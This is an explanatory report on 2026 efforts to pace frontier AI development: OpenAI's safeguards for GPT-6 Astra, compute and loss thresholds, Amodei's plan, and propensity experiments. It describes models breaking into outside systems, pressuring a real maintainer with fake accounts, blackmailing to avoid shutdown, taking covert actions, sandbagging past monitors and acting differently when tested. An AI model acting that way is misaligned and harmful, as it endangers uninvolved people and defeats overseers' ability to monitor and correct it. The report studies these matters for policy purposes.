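It is debatable whether all this amounts to zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI has described successes against two such systems, both of which it chose. In explaining its decision, it paraphrased the first condition and did not discuss whether Astra meets the second. But the framework allows for "holistic judgment", and test results are only a lower bound on what a model can do with more time or better tools. If OpenAI had waited for undeniable proof, it would have continued to develop the model under weaker controls in the meantime.

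### What the finding caused and what the break-in caused

The finding about Astra was one reason for the slowdown. Another was that some weeks earlier, during an internal test at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both developments as reasons for slowing down. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), which described the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. But the best-known part of the slowdown, a two-week stop in training, seems to have followed mainly from the break-in. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training for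 two weeks after the incident to secure its training systems. Axios reported that an OpenAI employee had told a security conference, earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The slowdown had therefore begun before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

The table separates the measures as far as OpenAI's statements allow. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

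| What OpenAI stopped or added | Main cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Break-in | A limited form returned "fairly quickly", the rest case by case |
| Stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Break-in | Two weeks |
| Stopped work with Astra that fell below the new security standard | Capability finding | From 7 August, with a significant amount still on hold on 18 August |
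| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | Until 28 August |
| Monitored all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Both | Continuing |
| Monitored all other use of Astra with tools | Capability finding | Continuing |

The framework has no threshold for incidents. The closest it comes is a commitment to review safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working. Even so, the incident stopped a broader range of work than the formal finding did. It also happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, when the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. A company that waited for a model to reach the Critical threshold before securing its research systems would have acted too late.

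### The cost of the safeguards

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The monitoring covers GPT-5.6 Sol and other models as well as Astra, so the finding about Astra's capabilities accounts for only part of the added computing power.

The money pays for a layered monitoring system. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Unlike the expense of a two-week pause, this one continues for as long as the model runs and grows with use.

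OpenAI has not said how much the delays cost, beyond saying that the security work came at "great cost". In testing, one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of processor time, or 23 years on a single chip, not counting the processor time for the models that carried out the attacks.

The safeguards also hinder people who defend computer systems. To judge how serious a flaw is, defenders often need to demonstrate that an attack on it works. Astra completed only 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for such demonstrations with its ordinary safeguards, compared with 92% with the settings for vetted users. An attacker could make the same requests, so defenders who have not been vetted get little of this help.

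### How propensity helped to discharge the duty

To release Astra, OpenAI had to address the risk that criminals would use the model for attacks and the risk that the model would attack something on its own initiative. It relied on refusals, automatic filters and restricted access to limit criminal use. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

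For the second danger, the Preparedness Framework lists several claims that a developer can use to show that a model is safe. One is that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks autonomously. OpenAI could not use this claim for Astra, because it had just designated the model Critical for being able to attack hardened systems without human guidance. The remaining claims are that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, that oversight would catch harmful behavior, and that the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm. The first two of these are about propensity, so a duty triggered by a capability finding was met partly with evidence about Astra's propensities.

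The most prominent of this evidence was a test modelled on the break-in. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark its models had been attempting when they broke into Hugging Face, and added an easier target in the surrounding systems that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden target in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a later run of a slightly updated test, the rates were 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that protect the released product, so they measured the models' own behaviour.

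A broader simulation was also favourable to Astra. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' past work. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret key while investigating a fault and used it to read messages without asking.

### What the zero is worth

The test's one clear strength is that it can detect the behaviour, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed it more than half the time. A clean result on a test that every model passes would be much weaker evidence.

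The number of runs is probably not the main weakness either. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases in this test, which implies at least 400 runs. By the rule of three, no attacks in 400 runs would put the attack rate below about 0.75% in situations like those tested.

A more serious worry is that OpenAI designed the test after the break-in, knowing exactly what had gone wrong, and needed Astra to pass. A developer in this position can fix the particular fault that the test measures and leave related ones in place. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a response to the system card, saying that it had not built training exercises to target this test or reproduce the incident. It says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, and argues that the test shows whether the effects of that training carried over to an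 unfamiliar situation. This defence is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI also says that it built two of its other behavioural tests after Astra's training was complete, but does not say the same about this one.

OpenAI writes that the result of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, and that a test with two planted targets and unusually hard hacking problems provides "limited evidence about other tasks". It also acknowledges that Astra shows some test awareness, since it sometimes reasons about how it is being graded or monitored.

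An outside test of nearly the same question had less reassuring results. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. The targets were simulated, so nobody was harmed. Astra often considered that they might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected the results.

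The zero and the 12% could both be accurate, because the two tests used different situations. Together they suggest that OpenAI greatly reduced the specific behaviour behind the break-in without removing the model's wider tendency to go out of bounds when a problem is hard. A developer who could choose which test to submit would submit the one that found zero. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days and found low rates of misbehaviour, but concluded that these were not substantial evidence either way because the model so often recognised that it was in a test.

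OpenAI has monitoring as a second line of defence, but Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told Astra to deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in several other tests, including a version of the planted-target test in which researchers ordered Astra to attack.

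This affects the trigger as well as the safeguards. OpenAI concluded from capability tests that Astra was below Critical for biological and chemical weapons and below High for self-improvement. OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model deliberately doing badly on such tests, though it has no evidence that Astra did so without being told to. The finding that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity does not have this problem, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a real browser.

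### Did the framework require a halt?

On a strict reading of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI did less than it had promised. The framework's table of thresholds requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune read this as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold. But OpenAI paused only the work with Astra that fell below its new security standard.

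OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, when the new safeguards were already in place. On 7 August the company knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and for a model "forecasted to reach" that level, the framework requires extra safeguards, not a halt. The second is that the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate standards. The company could argue that it did this when it set the new security requirements, and that the work it allowed to continue met them. Elsewhere, the framework requires only safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

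These defences are probably enough to avoid a clear breach, but they also show that the word "halt" guaranteed little. The framework has detailed security requirements for High models but none for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to write the standard for ending the halt just when it needed to meet it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter ailabwatch had criticised the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how much assurance is required, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

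The narrower pause has some merit. Automatically stopping all work on OpenAI's best model would have discouraged the company from making the finding, for the reason Karnofsky gave at Anthropic. OpenAI's reading made candour easier and still delayed some work. But Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause, and did so in advance, whereas OpenAI kept the stricter wording and decided what it meant once a model was close to the threshold.

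OpenAI also made the decision internally. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which does the underlying work. OpenAI says the team remains.

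In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It does not seem to have done so. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, after it had concluded that Astra might be Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it applied the April 2025 definition of Critical to Astra. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to deployment, but it does not appear to have published a revised framework by the end of that month.

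## Compute limits and the 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models against their capability thresholds and judged the results themselves. A legislature that copied this approach would have to choose the tests, replace them as models improved and settle disputes over close results. California and New York avoided this by applying their frontier AI laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). This total, called training compute, is used as a proxy for a model's capability.

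### Why laws count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. For a typical language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are those in its training text. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 33 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. An inspector can check the developer's figure against its hardware. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take 58 days to reach 10^26, and a computing job of that size leaves purchase records and electricity bills.

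Counting operations also avoids two problems with capability tests. A developer can't lower the count by testing poorly, and a model can't lower it by failing tests on purpose. But the count is useful only if the models trained with the most compute are generally the most dangerous.

### Most Claude models fall below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that total covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

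California's law, SB 53, also counts the compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" along with the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the compute threshold by splitting the work into stages. The table applies the definition to some hypothetical models.

| Training | Frontier model under SB 53? | Does its developer owe duties for it? |
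|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^25 operations, then 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Yes, at 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 6 × 10^25, then 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | No, at 9 × 10^25 | No, however capable it is |
| A start-up adds 10^23 to another company's 2 × 10^26 model | Probably | Probably not, because the start-up has not itself used 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^25 to train a new model on the outputs of a 3 × 10^26 model | Probably not, because it does not modify the older model | Probably not |

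Although the duties fall on developers, nearly all concern frontier models. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It must publish a report whenever it releases a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents involving these models. If its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework for its frontier models.

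One large model can therefore bring a company under the law without bringing its other models under it. Anthropic could be a frontier developer and still not have to publish release reports for most of the Claude models people use. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trained every model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations under the law. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so the immediate effect is small, but the law matters most for developers that would not publish voluntarily.

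The obvious fix is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss strong models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers' models, the same as in the EU's AI Act.

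A tenfold cut would last only until algorithms became ten times more efficient. That would take about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10) at the threefold yearly improvement in Anthropic's example of a normal year, and about eight months at the 27-fold rate that doubles the overall pace. Checking would also get harder, because a developer could reach 10^25 in 58 days with 5,000 of the chips described above, and many more organisations can obtain 5,000 chips than 50,000. backslashN raises this problem for proposed international agreements, some of which rely on monitoring the largest computing centres.

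### Pretraining loss as a limit

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In November Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

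Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is its average error:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over *N* tokens. Better predictions mean a lower loss. (Perplexity, another common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.)

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists some of the figures, including scores on an index Anthropic uses to measure overall capability.

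| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage of training. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

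Developers can easily make a model's loss worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler change. If a token's probability falls from one half to one in a million, its loss rises by about 13. Doing this to roughly one token in 500 would add about 0.026 to the average loss, nearly the whole gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, if OpenAI's figures are in the usual units of natural logarithms per token.

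Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour a loss limit, provided that a competent third party enforces it. They expect auditors to catch blatant cheating, and think improving a flawed common standard would be easier than starting without one. They are more worried about an overhang, the stock of better training methods that companies would discover but not yet use. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, AI progress could quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

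### Kaplan's capability index

Kaplan would supplement loss with measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For overall capability Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form:

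expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this lets researchers place a model on the scale without running every benchmark.

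The index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, where loss did the opposite. As a legal trigger it has several weaknesses:

- **It runs out of hard questions.** Suppose *a* is 1. A model 4 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 6 units above scores 99.8%, so a large gain in capability barely shows.
- **Each company can have its own scale.** Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the notes in *Epoch AI*. A legislator who wrote "140" into a law would have to say whose 140.
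- **It averages.** A model could improve greatly at AI research and little at anything else, and the index would rise only slightly.
- **It depends on effort.** Until now companies have wanted high scores. If a high score brought a delay, they would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

An independent body could settle the choice of scale by running a shared set of unpublished tests, but it would constantly have to write new ones.

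### Amodei's plan and its triggers

Some of the pressure for a slowdown came from AI companies' own employees. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify when those tools should be used. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice.

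Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, gives a more specific outline for legislation. It rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The duties it proposes have quite different triggers.

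| Proposed duty | What starts it |
|---|---|
| Assess risks from misalignment, weak monitoring and poor security | Starting to train a new frontier model, or to use one internally |
| Disclose serious incidents publicly | An incident attributed to the model |
| Submit to testing by the government or licensed testers | Having a frontier model |
| Admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access | Being a frontier AI company |
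| Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones | The model has "significantly greater capabilities" |
| Stop a release, a training run or internal use | The government finds an unacceptable risk to the public |

Amodei also favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the government's power to block but expects contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent them. I think that is right, and it means that this duty, the most powerful in the plan, has a less definite trigger than the others.

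The waiting period, the newest idea, is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. No threshold or incident triggered the six-week delay, which Amodei described as a proactive choice.

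The estimated delays are modest. Lifland calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive about four months later, or 37 days later under Anthropic's version. Research would continue during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Still, both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain in his September essay.

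For these figures, Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, the delay would be shorter, by an amount that depends on how regulators defined the phrase.

### Measuring "significantly greater"

Suppose the law required a wait for any model that scored at least five points above its predecessor on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, so only 3.7 Sonnet would have triggered a wait. A company could avoid the wait by going from 133 to 140 in two steps of 3.5 points. It would be better to compare each model with the strongest one that has already completed a wait. If that were the 130-point model, the intermediate model at 136.5 would trigger a wait because it scored 6.5 points higher.

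Measurement error would cause further disputes. If each score had a standard error of two points, a measured difference of five points between two scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 10.5. A company could also improve the software around a model, or let the model reason for longer, and argue that the model itself had not changed.

The wording of Anthropic's promise has gaps too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes it in full. Anthropic promises that for the first 14 days "after training" a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Read literally, this allows Anthropic to use an unfinished version for this research while training continues. It is also unclear whether "the frontier" means Anthropic's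 best model or the whole industry's. If it means the industry's, a company slightly behind its rivals would never have to wait. Häggström, a mathematician, objects mainly that the wait is too short, since even six successive generations of models would add up to only 84 days.

A simpler rule would delay every new model unless the developer showed that the improvement was trivial. This would cause many false alarms, but each would do fairly little harm, because researchers could keep using the older model. The developer would have a reason to produce good measurements, and a vague result would lead to a short wait instead of an exemption.

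### Regulatory capture and covering whole companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). People who use that phrase usually worry that a leading company will help write rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and writes risk reports, so making both compulsory would cost it less than it would cost a company that does neither. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September essay on different grounds, arguing that the company winning the race should not set the pace.

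Some details are evidence against the charge of capture. McCandlish expects the 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would most affect the leading developer. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking protection from competitors and courts would more likely ask for the opposite. Karpf's objection is harder to answer, because companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of Anthropic's research pace show that even a well-placed evaluator may be unable to publish what it finds.

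Covering companies instead of models would partly answer the capture objection. A law could require any developer that spends more than a fixed amount on AI research to have evaluators, security measures and risk reports for all its leading models. Small companies would be exempt, and a large one could not escape by training more efficiently. The approach also suits dangers that arise across a company, such as automated research, in which many models and experiments contribute to the next system. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic already reports some of the necessary figures, including how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

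Research spending, or the computing power used for research, would be a better test of a company's size than revenue alone, because a new company can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. The AI Futures Project would go further and cap that computing power. By Cotra's square-root formula, halving the compute for experiments would slow algorithmic progress by 29% (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). Companies could relabel research as customer service or safety work, so inspectors would need to see how they actually used their chips.

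Rules that covered only large companies would still miss a small developer with a dangerous model, perhaps one it had stolen or trained on a stronger model's outputs. To cover such developers, a law would need a separate duty for anyone whose model showed a specified dangerous ability. Large companies would owe routine duties without anyone having to prove that a particular model was dangerous, and regulators could use the disputed capability tests only when deciding whether to restrict a model.

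## Experiments that measure what models tend to do

A law could attach a duty to what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm, which neither training compute nor a capability score shows. For instance, it could require outside monitoring of any model that attacks uninvolved people in more than 1% of a standard set of tasks. xAI's rule about lying on the MASK benchmark was a company version of this idea. To apply such a law, a regulator would need a test that gives roughly the same result when two competent laboratories run it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how close researchers are to having one.

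### The July 2026 incident and its replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well seven models could break into practice networks. It gave them internet access and switched off some safety filters to see their full ability. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Models had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

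In the worst incident, Mythos 5 failed to solve its exercise by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a public software project that it guessed was connected to the exercise. It used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, to accept the code. The project never accepted it, and AISI found no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. In some exercises, a configuration error had put the intended solution off limits, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried it anyway in 7 of 10 runs with this error. More faulty exercises would probably have produced a higher rate from the same model.

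Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case for AISI without using the internet. When the record of a task grows too long for a model to read, the software replaces it with a summary from which the model continues, a process called compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a second model generated realistic responses in place of the outside world.

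The researchers did this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information. They counted the attack as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

Mythos 5 continued in every run that had all 16 additions, so telling it that the victim was real did not lower the attack rate. The model had no trouble understanding the information. When the researchers stopped it at the same point and asked, it usually answered, after about four additions, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had a much larger effect, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. (The 95% interval for that 12% is 3% to 31%.)

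A regulator can't measure this propensity with a questionnaire, because six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although it really was 2026. The researchers suspect that training had favoured models whose reasoning lets them finish the task, but they call their evidence indirect.

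### How the starting point changes the rate

Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives the main figures from Anthropic's own replays. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs. When the researchers inserted remarks about the risk to real people into the model's earlier reasoning, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of runs, and in 5% when it had extra information that the developers were real and the approach was wrong.

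This fits AISI's result. If a model has a 5% chance of stopping in each run, it has a 28% chance (0.95^25) of continuing in all 25 runs.

The same model in the same scenario thus attacked in 13%, 83% or 95% of runs, depending on what it had already considered and how far it had gone. A test that always began with a fresh task would never produce the 95% figure, but one that always began halfway through an attack would provide little evidence of how often attacks begin.

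An earlier study by Anthropic shows how much the choice of situations matters. In September the company analysed four other incidents, in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises because someone had left internet access open by mistake. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of these incidents, involving six runs, or about 1 in 24,000. In a replica of the type of exercise that had led to the attacks, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the first covers several models, but most of the difference is probably due to the rarity of such situations.

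Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release. None of those tests included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Even a carefully designed propensity test can miss a behaviour if nobody thought of the situation that brings it out.

### One hundred similar scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the July behaviour was a fluke. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to break into it. The researchers recorded whether the model then sent malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

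| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
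| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5's written reasoning suggests that it mostly declined on principle, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult. With better tools or an easier target, GPT-5.5 might well attack. A rule based only on the rate would treat the two models alike, which is the confusion between propensity and capability that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticised.

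Even the 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early. The model reasons at such length that those runs reached the limit on how much text it can handle.

### Blackmail and covert action

Earlier experiments had shown that small changes to a scenario can produce very different rates. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

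The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself or its assigned goal. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared. When they kept the pressure but told the model not to do such things, the rate fell from 96% to 37%. An experiment like this is good evidence that models will do something under pressure. It does not show how often they will do it in deployment, because nobody knows how often an email assistant meets this combination of circumstances.

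The researchers knew of no such cases in real use at the time. Anthropic (2026) has since described a similar one. A volunteer maintainer of a public software library rejected a change that an autonomous agent had proposed, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to reverse the decision.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research of how often models take covert actions. It defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles against deception before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training and included more than 180 environments.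 Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

A thirtyfold fall across so many environments would be strong evidence that a developer had met its duty if the training had not also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested.

### Test awareness

The Anthropic blackmail study shows how large the effect of test awareness might be. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested.

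A reported rate mixes the two kinds of run:

reported rate = *a* × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when not suspicious)

where *a* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. With Opus 4's two rates, a model that was suspicious in half its runs would score 31%, and one that was suspicious in 90% would score 11%. The second model would look almost three times as safe, although it would behave exactly like the first whenever it thought the situation was real.

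The Opus 4 figures alone don't prove that suspicion caused the restraint, since the runs that aroused suspicion could have differed in other ways. Schoen and colleagues tested this directly by altering the models' reasoning. Removing signs of test awareness led to more covert actions, and adding them led to fewer. So greater awareness probably caused some of the thirtyfold fall, though their experiments don't show exactly how much.

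AISI and Anthropic both found that models newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they interpret the drop differently. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model started attacks in 0% to 13% of runs. Anthropic thinks better training may be part of the reason, and its September study found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI points out that the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and says it cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

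Both explanations could be partly right, and the existing tests can't settle how much to credit each. That would take enough runs in which the newer models suspected nothing, and those runs are hard to identify. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Discarding only the runs in which a model mentioned its suspicion might therefore leave many in which it was suspicious.

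A model that believes the websites and people it encounters are simulated may attack them more often, because it thinks that nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra was right, so its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack real people.

AISI nevertheless recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Its main reason is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 said the same thing about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, although the work was real. Following the recommendation would cause some false alarms, but models' claims to be in a simulation have proved unreliable.

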